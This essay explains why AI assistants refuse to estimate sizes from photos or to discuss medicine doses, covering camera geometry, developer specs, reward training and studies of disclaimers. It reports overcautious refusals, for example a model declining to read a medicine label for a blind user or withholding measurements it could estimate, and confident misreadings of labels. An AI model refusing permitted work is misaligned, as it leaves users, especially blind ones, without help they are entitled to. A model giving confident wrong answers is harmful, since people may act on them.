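# When AI assistants decline to estimate sizes from photos or to advise on medicines

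## What it means for an assistant to decline a size or a dose

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accept a photo together with a question about it. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and replies in text, produces the answer. These assistants have often declined to answer two sorts of question. When a user asks how wide, deep or far away something in a photo is, the assistant may reply that it cannot measure from images. When a user asks about a medicine, it may send them to a doctor or pharmacist instead of answering. Leading models of 2023 and 2024 often refused to give any measurement, while several models of 2026 give one even when the photo lacks the evidence for it. Both kinds of refusal matter most to blind and low-vision users, who turn to these assistants for visual information that a sighted person could usually get by looking again.

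### Four replies to two questions

Suppose someone photographs an alcove beside a chimney and asks whether a cabinet 90 cm wide will fit. Someone else photographs a bottle of Tylenol Extra Strength, an American brand of acetaminophen (paracetamol) in 500 mg caplets, and asks how many to take. Each might get any of four replies.

| Reply | The alcove | The pill bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't give measurements from photos." | "I can't advise on doses." |
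| Deferral | "Measure the opening with a tape." | "Please ask your pharmacist." |
| Best estimate with a caveat | "Probably about 95 cm, but it could be anything from 80 to 110, so measure before you buy." | "The label allows adults two caplets every six hours, and no more than six in 24 hours. Count any other acetaminophen you have taken today." |
| Plain answer | "Yes, it will fit." | "Take two." |

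An abstention is any reply that withholds the requested answer, whatever the reason. A refusal is an abstention caused by a rule or a trained habit rather than a lack of evidence. If an assistant would say it can't give measurements even if the photo included a ruler, it is refusing. A deferral sends the user to someone or something else for the answer, such as a pharmacist or a tape measure. A best estimate is the most likely value or answer, given with a range or a statement of how sure the model is. A caveat is a warning or statement of doubt attached to an answer that the user still gets.

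Real replies mix these, and researchers disagree on how to count the mixtures. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, treats abstention as a spectrum that includes even a cautious answer with a disclaimer. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) counts a hedged answer as an attempt to answer. Abstention rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, since an assistant that always gave the alcove's width as a range would be abstaining by the first definition and answering by the second. I think most users would agree that the second definition fits these two cases better, because they can act on a range of widths but not on a refusal.

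A reply can go wrong through over-caution or hallucination. Over-caution is declining or deferring when a careful answer would have served the user better, as when a blind person wants a medicine bottle's label read aloud and is told "ask your pharmacist". Hallucination is content in an answer that has no basis in the image or in fact. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses medicine doses to illustrate how small such an error can look, giving the example of 100 mg in place of 200 mg.

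### Missing evidence and withheld answers

An assistant may answer "I can't help with that" to both a question about an alcove's size and a question about a dose, but for quite different reasons. Wen and colleagues propose separating such reasons by having a system score three things from 0 to 1: how far anyone could answer the question as posed, how confident the model is in its answer, and how well the question and answer fit human values such as safety and privacy. The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers if all three are 1. For other combinations, the designer chooses how to combine the scores.

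The alcove photo scores low for answerability because it shows nothing of known size. It scores high for human values, since nobody comes to harm from learning the width of an alcove. The pill bottle photo scores high for answerability and low for human values. The label gives the standard dose, so a model that can read it has good grounds for confidence and would decline only because of a worry about harm, or a rule written because of that worry. Changing the assistant's rules would therefore not help it estimate the alcove's width, because the photo lacks the necessary information. More photos would not help with the dose if the assistant's rules forbid it to discuss doses.

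It is hard to tell from outside why an assistant declined. Suresh and colleagues sort refusals into evidence-based ones, safety ones and generic ones that give no clear reason. They warn that declining an unanswerable question does not show that the model detected the missing evidence. In one experiment, they used harmless questions that could not be answered from the accompanying images, and added an instruction to refuse dangerous requests but answer benign ones normally. When the instruction came before the question, the refusal rate of the smallest of their three models was 13.2 percentage points higher than on the same images and questions without the instruction. The rates for the other two models changed less, and one hardly changed at all.

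Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that the two reasons for declining did not always occur together in daily use. For two weeks in late 2024, 20 blind and low-vision people used an app that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from that year. The researchers judged 549 of their questions answerable, and the app abstained on 59 of these, or 10.8%. Requests to read text accounted for 28 of the abstentions, mostly because the model treated the content as sensitive. Yet the app gave confident-sounding answers instead of abstaining when text was too poor to read.

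A question is answerable if the image and general knowledge provide enough evidence to answer it. The researchers give the example of a photo of a cat, which can show whether the cat is awake but not what it is feeling. With sizes, whether a question is answerable also depends on how precise the user needs the answer to be. The alcove photo may well show whether a 30 cm bin will fit but not whether the 90 cm cabinet will.

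An assistant could use selective answering, which means answering only when its confidence reaches a threshold, say 80%, and abstaining otherwise. This depends on calibration, or how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence, about eighty are correct. A model that is right only half the time at that confidence will still pass the threshold and mislead the user.

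### Why one photo does not fix a size

The difficulty with the alcove comes from the geometry of cameras. In the simplest model, the pinhole camera, light from an object passes through a small hole and lands on an image plane behind it. Similar triangles on either side of the hole give the formula

image height = focal length × real height ÷ distance

Here the focal length (the distance between the hole and the image plane) and the image height are both in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a wardrobe 2 m tall and 10 m away spans 1,000 × 2 ÷ 10 = 200 pixels. A doll's-house wardrobe 0.2 m tall and 1 m away also spans 1,000 × 0.2 ÷ 1 = 200 pixels. The image height stays the same whenever the real height and the distance are multiplied by the same number. Because of this scale ambiguity, one photo alone is not enough to tell a small near object from a large distant one.

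Knowing the focal length gives only the ratio of height to distance, which is 0.2 in both cases, so it does not determine the object's size. A sharper picture does not help either. Finding the size requires a real length, such as the distance to the object from a depth sensor, the gap between two camera positions, or the size of something in view.

Without such help, a model has to guess from cues. *Ill-Posed by Design* (Meivar, Perek and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual size of that type of object, the things near it, its apparent size in the image and the perspective of the scene. These cues help somewhat with a microwave, because microwaves come in a narrow range of sizes, but less with an alcove, which a builder can make any width. Even a person estimating from the paper's everyday photos came within 10% on only 39.3% of the dimensions.

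An assistant can answer some size questions from a photo without knowing any real length. One of the blind participants in the diary study, who makes clay sculptures, wanted to know how large a mug's handle was relative to its body. The photo shows that ratio because the two parts are at nearly the same distance from the camera.

The same reasoning explains why a reference object, something of known size in the photo, works so well. An international standard fixes the width of a bank card at 85.6 mm. If the card spans 100 pixels, each pixel stands for 0.856 mm at that distance. An object that spans 350 pixels in the same plane, facing the camera, is then 350 × 0.856 mm wide, or about 300 mm. The calculation doesn't require the focal length or the distance, because both are the same for the two objects and cancel out.

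The user could hold a card flat against the front edge of the alcove and take the photo square on. If the card spans 100 pixels and the opening 1,075, the opening is about 92 cm wide and the cabinet fits with 2 cm to spare. But if the card actually spans 103 pixels, the opening is only 89.3 cm wide and the cabinet doesn't fit. A useful answer here includes a range, because a three-pixel error can change whether the cabinet fits.

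The card also has to be in the same plane as the width being measured. If the camera is 2 m from the front edge of an alcove 40 cm deep, a card held at the front would make the back wall seem a sixth narrower than it is. An assistant that asks for a card and explains where to hold it can give an estimate, with a stated margin, that it couldn't give otherwise.

### Four steps of medicine question

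Questions about medicines vary in how much the answer depends on the person asking. It depends least on the person when the assistant reads a label aloud, more when it identifies a loose pill, more still when it states a general fact such as the maximum dose on the label, and most when it advises the person what to take.

A photo that shows a whole medicine label contains everything an assistant needs to read it aloud. A sighted person can read the same words on the bottle, so refusing to read them out withholds information only from people who cannot see it. The danger is that the assistant will misread the label. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, a report for the American Foundation for the Blind, quote a person who asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of topical medication and got the reply "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". That user caught the mistake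 because the medication was not a tablet. A wrong number of tablets on a bottle of tablets would have been much harder to catch.

To identify a loose pill, an assistant has to match its shape, colour and any stamped code to a known product, which takes knowledge from outside the picture. The right answer does not depend on who asks, but the photo may not show enough to identify the pill, for instance when the stamped side faces down. If the assistant names the wrong product, its later answers about the dose will be unreliable.

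General facts look simpler than they are. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, set out the adult limits on three American labels:

| Product | Dose and interval | Most in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Tylenol Regular Strength (325 mg) | 2 tablets every 4–6 hours | 10 tablets (3,250 mg) |
| Tylenol Extra Strength (500 mg) | 2 caplets every 6 hours | 6 caplets (3,000 mg) |
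| Advil (ibuprofen, 200 mg) | 1 tablet every 4–6 hours, or 2 if 1 does not work | 6 tablets (1,200 mg) |

Acetaminophen also has a general daily maximum of 4,000 mg, but the lower limits on the packets still apply. An assistant that quotes 4,000 mg to the owner of the Extra Strength bottle gives the wrong limit for that product, even though the figure is correct for the drug in general. Still, nothing in the table depends on who is asking, as long as they are an adult.

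Advice to a particular person depends on facts about that person. Kousar and colleagues collected 230 questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit, and had two annotators decide whether the label's rules permitted the proposed dose. One person wanted to take another 500 mg of acetaminophen because the first 500 mg had not worked well enough. The annotators marked the question ambiguous because the person had not said when they took the first dose. Other answers depend on a medical condition. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) includes a question template, drawn from use of Google's Gemini app, for asking whether a medicine is safe with the user's condition.

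At this most personal step, the assistant may lack evidence as well as worry about harm. The user can often supply what is missing. The assistant can ask when the user last took paracetamol, and the answer fills the gap just as the bank card gives a scale for the alcove. Other personal questions already contain enough facts to answer, and the annotators could settle 188 of the 230 with a yes or a no. That share is weak evidence about medicine questions in general, because the researchers chose two drugs with clear labels, left out children and prescription interactions, and reworded some questions to make them clearer.

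### Who asks, and how often

People now routinely ask chatbots about their health. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day bring healthcare questions to ChatGPT, and that these questions make up more than 5% of all messages. In the United States, seven in ten of these conversations take place outside 8am to 5pm, when a user referred to a doctor may have to wait. KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, found that 29% of US adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier.

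Questions about medicines make up a sizeable part of people's use of AI for health. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% used chatbots for at least one health reason and 22% used them for information about treatments. In a late 2025 Gallup survey, 46% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days had used it to understand the side effects of medication. Merck Manuals' *More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools for Medical Information* (2026) comes closest to measuring questions about dose. It found that 26% reported asking about side effects or dosage, so the share who asked how much to take must be smaller. None of these surveys separates requests to read a label from requests for personal advice.

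Many blind and low-vision people regularly use AI to describe images. Hanuschock and Silverman drew on a 2025 survey in which 79% of blind and low-vision participants did so. Of those users, 51% used it at least once a day, 93% used it to read text, and 76% used it to work out details of objects, such as what is in a can. People who answer a survey about AI may be keener on it than others, so the 79% could be too high for blind and low-vision people as a whole. Be My Eyes (2026), whose app offers AI descriptions as well as video calls with sighted volunteers, reports more than a million blind or low-vision users.

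## How training and written rules shape the two behaviours

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all published something about medical advice, but none appears to have published a rule against estimating sizes from photos. Even so, a leading 2023 model declined to give sizes almost every time. Its refusals came from training and hid some ability to do the task.

### Models that would not give a number

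*SpatialVLM*, a November 2023 paper by Chen, Xu and colleagues, tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images, on 215 questions about distances, heights and similar quantities in photos. GPT-4V gave a number for about two of them (1.0%). It often replied instead with an apology that the image "does not offer precise references for measurement".

The apology is geometrically correct, but it is a weak reason to give no figure, because human annotators answered every question from the same photos. Their figures were rough, and they tended to round 0.8 m up to 1 m, but users often want a rough figure.

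Some older models in the same test answered much more often. Google's PaLI, trained heavily on image captions, gave a number for 52.0% of the questions, and Google's PaLM-E, which was also trained on robotics data, gave one for 83.2%. Some of the weaker models replied "No." when asked "Can you tell me the distance between ...". Chen and colleagues think the training data made the weaker models reluctant to answer. Web captions seldom state how far apart two things are. I doubt this fully explains GPT-4V's reluctance, because PaLI was trained on captions too and still answered about half the time. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4V to refuse "ungrounded inferences", chiefly guesses about people that a photo could not support. That training may have made it refuse to estimate distances too, though OpenAI has never confirmed this.

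The researchers' own remedy was to train a model on measurements. Their software found and described the objects in a photo, estimated the depth of each point in metres, calculated the distances between objects, and put the results into templates such as "How far is A from B?" It produced 2 billion questions and answers from 10 million photos, half of them about quantities. Adding this data to a model's training raised how often it gave a number from 88.8% to 99.0%, and the share of its answers that fell between half and twice the annotators' figure from 33.9% to 37.2%.

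Every quantity question in such a dataset has a number as its answer. A model trained only on these questions has no examples where the right reply is that the photo gives no scale. This may be one reason several 2026 models answer even when the evidence is missing.

### What a better prompt uncovered

A year later, the refusals had become less uniform. Liao, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) built a 271-question test, Q-Spatial Bench, for *Reasoning Paths with Reference Objects Elicit Quantitative Spatial Reasoning*. For 170 questions, annotators measured distances in detailed 3D scans of rooms. For the other 101, the researchers took new iPhone photos and measured the real scenes. An answer counted as right if it was between half and twice the true value, and a reply without a number counted as wrong.

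The researchers tried four prompts. One was the question alone. Another added "Let's think step by step", and a third also told the model to start by finding good reference objects. The longest told the model to analyse the question, list up to ten things in the image that could serve as a scale, plan how to use them, and then carry out the plan. The table gives the percentage of right answers, with the room scans before the slash and the new photos after it.

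| Prompt | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4V | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.6 / 1.0 | 28.2 / 18.8 | 69.4 / 61.1 |
| Step by step | 2.9 / 4.2 | 56.5 / 46.5 | 70.2 / 59.7 |
| Step by step, starting with reference objects | 6.5 / 5.4 | 54.9 / 53.5 | 72.0 / 62.7 |
| Four set steps | 53.7 / 43.2 | 53.1 / 35.7 | 63.3 / 58.7 |

Liao and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro "consistently refuses to provide the measurements" when given only the question. Gentle encouragement barely changed this, but the four-step prompt raised its share of correct answers from under 1% to about half. The photos were the same and nobody had retrained the model, so it could already estimate some of the measurements it had refused to give.

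The model's estimates were still rough. For an alcove 92 cm wide, any answer between half and twice the true width, or 46 cm to 184 cm, would count as right, yet the model failed on about half the questions. A user choosing a cabinet would have learned little from the number alone, though it would have been of some help in judging whether a room was nearer 3 m or 10 m long.

The scores also don't separate a model's willingness to estimate from its skill at estimating. An open model, LLaVA-v1.6-34b, scored 60.6% on the room scans with the question alone, well ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4V. The researchers read its replies and found that it essentially predicted numbers without any visible reasoning. Its score fell to 36.6% on the new photos.

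GPT-4o's replies suggested why reference objects might help. In one, it judged the height of a pile of towels from the kitchen counter beside it, which it took to be 36 inches high. GPT-4o was right 83% of the time when it used a reference object (45 of 54 answers) and 64% of the time when it did not (114 of 177). After the researchers adjusted for the true distance and for which half of the test a question came from, the odds of a right answer were still about 2.7 times higher with a reference object.

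That gap probably overstates how much the method itself helps. Photos with a counter or a door in view may be easier, and the analysis did not control for this. Telling GPT-4o to look for reference objects raised its score by less than three points on either half of the test. The long prompt seems to have helped Gemini 1.5 Pro by getting it to attempt an answer at all.

### What developers have written about medical advice

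Two kinds of document are relevant to advice on medicines. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a product. A behaviour document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, describes how the model should reply, and the company trains the model to follow it.

In 2025, a change to OpenAI's written rules was mistaken for a change in ChatGPT's behaviour. On 29 October, OpenAI combined the usage policies for its products into a single list. According to techyes, the list prohibited "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The betting platform Kalshi then posted that ChatGPT would no longer provide health or legal advice. Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, replied that this was untrue, and the news site The Decoder reported that earlier versions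 of the policy had contained similar warnings.

Quoting the limit on the Tylenol bottle's label is hardly the "tailored" advice the policy describes, but telling someone with liver disease how many caplets they can safely take comes much closer.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior", had a rule headed "Provide information without giving regulated advice". The commentator Mowshowitz lists it at "developer level" in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, so a company that builds an app on OpenAI's model can switch off a developer-level default, but the app's user cannot. A firm making a tool for nurses could therefore permit fuller advice, but someone using ChatGPT at home could not get it by claiming to be a nurse.

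The heading requires information, so a bare "ask your pharmacist" would fall short. The October 2025 version supports the same reading. OpenAI (2025) lists "providing incorrect medication dosages" as an example of an execution error, in which the model understands the task but gets it wrong. The remedies it lists include avoiding factual errors, expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make their own decisions. The danger in that passage is a wrong dose, not every mention of a dose. OpenAI also wrote that it preferred to make as many instructions as possible easy to override, to "avoid being paternalistic".

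On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, and care includes following relevant professional norms.

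These values can conflict when someone asks about a medicine, because professional norms might favour a referral while human agency favours an explanation. The new Spec warns against a model that privately decides what someone really wants, "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse", in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice, so a sharp change in how OpenAI wants its models to handle medicine questions seems unlikely.

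The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution is more direct about needless caution. It says that Claude fails when it refuses a reasonable request because of unlikely harms or adds unnecessary caveats. It also says Claude should give frank advice that fits the person's situation, which is close to the tailored advice that OpenAI's usage policy restricts. But in its example about maximum medication doses, Claude may give a user more latitude if it has good evidence that they are a doctor. This implies that an anonymous user may get a more guarded answer, even though the maximum dose of a drug like Tylenol is on the packet.

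Google and Microsoft have said less about the downsides of declining. In its policy guidelines for the Gemini app, Google aims for as much helpfulness as possible without outputs that could cause real-world harm, such as medical information that conflicts with scientific consensus. The guidelines rule out bad answers but don't specify how readily Gemini should give good ones. In its consumer terms for Copilot, as revised in October 2025, Microsoft told users not to rely on the assistant for important advice. This shifts responsibility to users but doesn't specify how Copilot should respond when they ask for such advice.

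### Where the rules are silent

When OpenAI published the February 2025 Spec, it described the section on refusals as "fully covering all the reasons we intend for our models to refuse". By that standard, a model that refuses to estimate the width of an alcove is making a mistake, unless a rule about harm or privacy applies. The general guidance on honesty would favour giving a range, or saying that nothing in the photo gives a scale. But no developer appears to have specified how wide the range should be, when the model should ask for a reference object, or when a guess is too imprecise to be worth giving.

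The public rules on medicines also leave gaps. The heading permits information and forbids regulated advice, but it does not settle whether an answer to "Can I take two more now?" would be information or advice. OpenAI acknowledged that the public Spec might not include every detail of the behaviour it intends. It also wrote that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) found the same admission in the version of October 2026. A user who gets a refusal from ChatGPT therefore cannot tell from the Spec alone whether OpenAI intended it.

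### How training turns a rule into a habit

A model first learns to predict text and then learns which replies people prefer. Raters see two replies to the same question and choose the better one. From their choices, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give each reply a score. In the usual formula,

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose raters choose "Please ask your pharmacist" over the dose on the label 73% of the time. That reply then scores one point higher than the dose, because 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1) is about 0.73. Further training pushes the assistant towards replies with high scores, so it becomes more likely to refer users to a pharmacist.

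Raters see only a tiny sample of the questions users later ask, so the reward model has to generalise from them. If an apology scored well on dangerous questions, it may also score well on harmless ones that look similar.

A rater looking at a photo of an alcove cannot check whether it is 95 cm wide, but can see that "I can't give an exact distance" contains nothing false. Raters instructed to penalise invented facts could reasonably prefer the refusal. Such preferences would produce GPT-4V's behaviour even if nobody had written a rule about measurements. This is a conjecture, because OpenAI has not released the ratings that would test it.

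Developers also use models to grade replies against written rules, which costs less than paying people. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a system in which a copy of GPT-4 used a rubric to sort each reply into one of several classes: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in a poor style (evasive or rambling, for example), a reply with forbidden content, or a safe reply that answered the question. OpenAI then rewarded refusals of harmful requests and answers to requests it knew to be safe. The model learns to refuse a question like "How many of these can I take?" if the developer classifies it with questions about self-harm, but learns to answer it if the developer classifies it with questions about reading a label.

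In August 2025, with the release of GPT-5, OpenAI described a change from this all-or-nothing choice to what it calls safe completions. Under the older approach, the model learned to judge from the request whether to comply or refuse. Under the newer one, training judges the reply, and the model tries to be as helpful as it can within the safety rules. The reward multiplies two scores, each between 0 and 1:

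reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose each answer to the Tylenol question is scored by multiplying its helpfulness by its safety. A flat refusal is perfectly safe but nearly useless, so it might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A confident answer with a dangerous dose might look helpful but still score 0.8 × 0 = 0. The label's dose with its 24-hour limit might score 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the model learns to give that answer.

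This works only if the safety score is sensible. If the grader's rules treat any dose as unsafe, an answer giving the dose on the label earns nothing, and a refusal again scores higher. OpenAI designed the method mainly for requests that could serve both harmless and harmful ends, such as a question about igniting fireworks, so its effect on everyday questions about painkillers is less certain. It also does little to help with estimating the alcove's size, because safety wasn't the reason for declining.

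### Paying a model to admit that it does not know

For sizes, a more relevant part of training is the score for declining to answer. Many training tasks have an answer that a computer can check, and a simple scheme gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess scores 0.3 points on average, while declining scores 0. Guessing never scores worse than declining, so the model learns to guess.

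Scoring errors and abstentions separately changes this. If a wrong answer loses 1 point and an abstention still scores 0, the same guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so abstaining is better. The model gains by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds 50%. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the break-even rises to 75%. A developer can therefore use the penalty to set how confident the model must be before it answers.

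The scheme is harder to apply to sizes because someone has to decide how close an estimate must be to count as right. With the four-step prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro came within a factor of two on 53.7% of the room-scan questions. If all its failures were wrong answers that lost 1 point each, it would average about 0.07 points per question, so answering would score slightly better than abstaining. If a right answer had to be within 10% of the true size, far fewer answers would qualify, and the same scheme would teach the model to abstain. The tolerance could therefore determine whether a model guesses or refuses, even if what it can see stays the same. Giving credit for a range that contains the true size, and more credit for a narrower one, would encourage the model to report a best estimate.

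A penalty for errors can also encourage over-caution. If a model loses no points for abstaining, it can decline to read a medicine label whenever it is unsure, even when the text is legible. A developer who knows which training questions are answerable can penalise the model for declining them. Suppose it loses half a point for declining an answerable question and still loses 1 point for a wrong answer. Answering then becomes worthwhile at a 25% chance of being right, down from 50%. But a dose with only a 25% chance of being right is dangerous, so the developer would need a heavier penalty for a wrong dose than for a wrong guess about furniture.

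### Instructions from the company behind the app

Written instructions also shape what a trained model does. Many people use these models through another company's app, and that company, the operator, can add instructions that the user never sees. A pharmacy chain might tell its assistant to discuss opening hours and refer every question about doses to the pharmacist. An app for blind users might tell the same model to read all labels aloud in full. OpenAI gives operators "broad latitude", trusting that those who impose overly strict rules on users will lose out in an open market. Competition does little to help a blind user, though, when only one app offers the camera features they need.

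Operators' rules can also block questions they were meant to allow. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 open-weight models in 21 narrow roles, each with written instructions listing what the assistant should and should not discuss. The test included 50 questions that belonged to each role and thousands that plainly did not.

In English, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model refused 99.9% of the plainly off-topic questions, but it also refused about 27% of the questions it was meant to answer. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 wrongly refused about 26%. Meta's small Llama-3.1 model accepted 99.5% of the on-topic questions but refused only 25.5% of the off-topic ones. The largest Qwen-3 model, from Alibaba, got about 99% right on both counts, so a model can reliably refuse off-topic questions without refusing many on-topic ones. The test did not cover photos or doses,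 but it shows that an assistant may refuse a question that neither the model's developer nor the app's operator wanted it to refuse.

### Fewer disclaimers, but still plenty of referrals

Medical disclaimers became much rarer in AI models' answers between 2022 and 2025. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, defined these as explicit statements that the model is not a licensed professional and that its answer cannot replace medical advice. They tested models on 500 medical questions, 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photos of skin conditions, pairing each image with a question a patient might ask, such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" They ran each test three times per model between February and April 2025 and grouped the results by the model's release year.

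| Year of release | Medical questions | Medical images |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | – |
| 2023 | 12.4% | 19.6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | – |
| 2025 | 0.97% | 1.05% |

The figures for questions fall clearly, although the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The last figure for images looks too low, since a plain average over the four models from 2025 and three types of image is about 10%. Two of those models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, gave no disclaimers with images, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them with only 3.1% of skin photos. But Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them with 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin photos. Disclaimers on images probably became about half as common, with large differences between companies.

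Answers to questions about medicines rarely included disclaimers, even before disclaimers declined overall. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but to 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. Across all the models and years, the rate for medication questions was 2.5%, the lowest of the five categories. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers may have concentrated on emotionally sensitive subjects and underestimated the risk of factual errors about drugs. They could not see how the companies had trained the models, so they could not tell which changes caused the decline.

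They also did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, and such advice remains common. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) gave 227 real patients' questions about undiagnosed symptoms to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the patient should see a medical professional. Grok 3, which had given no disclaimers in the earlier study, told the patient outright to see a professional in 89% of its answers.

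Some of those referrals look like over-caution. A doctor and a psychologist judged 77 of the 227 questions to be low urgency, meaning that online advice would do at first. Even for these, GPT-4o, Claude and Grok mostly recommended outright that the patient see a professional, when "see a doctor if it gets worse" might have been enough. The models did make more urgent referrals when symptoms were serious. Reis and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the answers, and its agreement with two doctors ranged from moderate to substantial, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The patients were asking about symptoms, and the models may well treat a question about a packet of ibuprofen differently. Unlike a bare deferral, a referral at the end of a full answer does not deprive anyone of information.

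Other studies found disclaimers in most answers. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, which tested hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, GPT-4o included one in 96.9% of its responses, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 76.8% and Claude in 60.0%. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in only 11.7% of the answers about mammograms from GPT-4o's May 2024 version and in none from its November version. The two studies' stated definitions were similar, so the difference may come from the wording of the questions, the type of image or the version of the model. *But it sounded confident*, a study of how people make medical decisions with chatbots, cites recent work that found disclaimers in about 70% to 100% of answers. A single rate for "AI models" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the question, the model and the date.

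Whether a given chatbot refuses can depend on the date. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* asked four chatbots to recommend homeopathic remedies and found that refusals clustered around certain dates and certain chatbots. The paper concluded that the refusals had more to do with changes to the chatbots than with the patients' complaints. Two people with the same complaint could get a recommendation one week and a refusal the next, with no way of knowing that the developer had changed anything.

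## The case for declining and sending the user elsewhere

A steady policy of declining certain questions and naming a better source is easier to defend than refusals that come and go with each software update, and people who work on patient safety have emphasised the case for it. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, from the American patient-safety organisation ECRI, ranked chatbots first among the hazards of 2026, ahead of sudden losses of access to patient records and of fake or substandard medical products. ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, said that algorithms "cannot replace the expertise, education, and experience of medical professionals".

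ECRI accepts that chatbots can give valuable help and asks users to check every answer with "a knowledgeable source", but it doesn't ask chatbots to refuse. Its position supports a policy of declining only if one also believes that many people won't check.

### Why a wrong answer may be worse than none

The first argument for declining is that a wrong answer can cause irreversible harm. Too much acetaminophen can destroy the liver, and someone who has taken a dangerous amount may feel nearly well for the first day. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which supervises trials of medical AI in that state, applies a similar principle. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office becomes less willing to test a tool as the tool's possible errors become more harmful and harder to reverse.

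The number of users adds to the worry. About 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health each day. If one in 10,000 of them got a harmful answer, that would be 4,000 people a day, far more than any one pharmacist could mislead.

Users often can't see the AI's error. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes a woman with a visual impairment who holds two almost identical medicine boxes, takes the one her phone's AI picks out, and learns only later that it was wrong. A sighted person could have checked the answer by comparing the boxes. Anders Søgaard, a Copenhagen computer scientist whose team tested 13 models on tasks that blind people had described, told Hildebrandt that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers". If so, users can't judge from a model's confident tone when to be careful. Søgaard proposes that models signal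 doubt in time for users to act on it, which might mean declining or asking for another photo.

An assistant also lacks most of what a doctor would look up. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full medical record can add to a decision about renewing a prescription: kidney and liver tests, blood pressure over time, allergies, and notes from a recent hospital stay during which a dose may have changed. The assistant could get some of this by asking the user, but few people know their latest kidney results. The memorandum also notes that patients may not volunteer a new diagnosis of kidney disease or a recent pregnancy.

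An assistant that sees only the Advil packet could read it perfectly and still give bad advice to someone who takes the blood thinner apixaban, because Advil contains ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding when taken with apixaban. The memorandum proposes asking anyone who renews apixaban whether they have recently started a drug of ibuprofen's type, and passing the case to a doctor if they have.

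Sending the user elsewhere can supply the missing information for sizes, which a tape measure can provide, but only part of it for medicines. A pharmacist has the pharmacy's record of past prescriptions, can question the patient face to face, and may remember them. Yet the same memorandum shows that professionals often work without a full record. Most American states let a pharmacist give an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone, and doctors covering for a colleague may approve a queue of renewals with little review of each. The pharmacist usually knows more than the chatbot, but the gap is smaller than people who argue for deferral tend to assume.

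ECRI objects that chatbots sound confident and always provide an answer, even an unreliable one. "Always" is too strong, since some models have often refused to estimate sizes. Still, if a fluent answer makes people feel no need to check it, a warning at the end may do little, and withholding the answer may be the only reliable way to make them look elsewhere. The case for declining depends more on whether users react this way than on anything about medicine.

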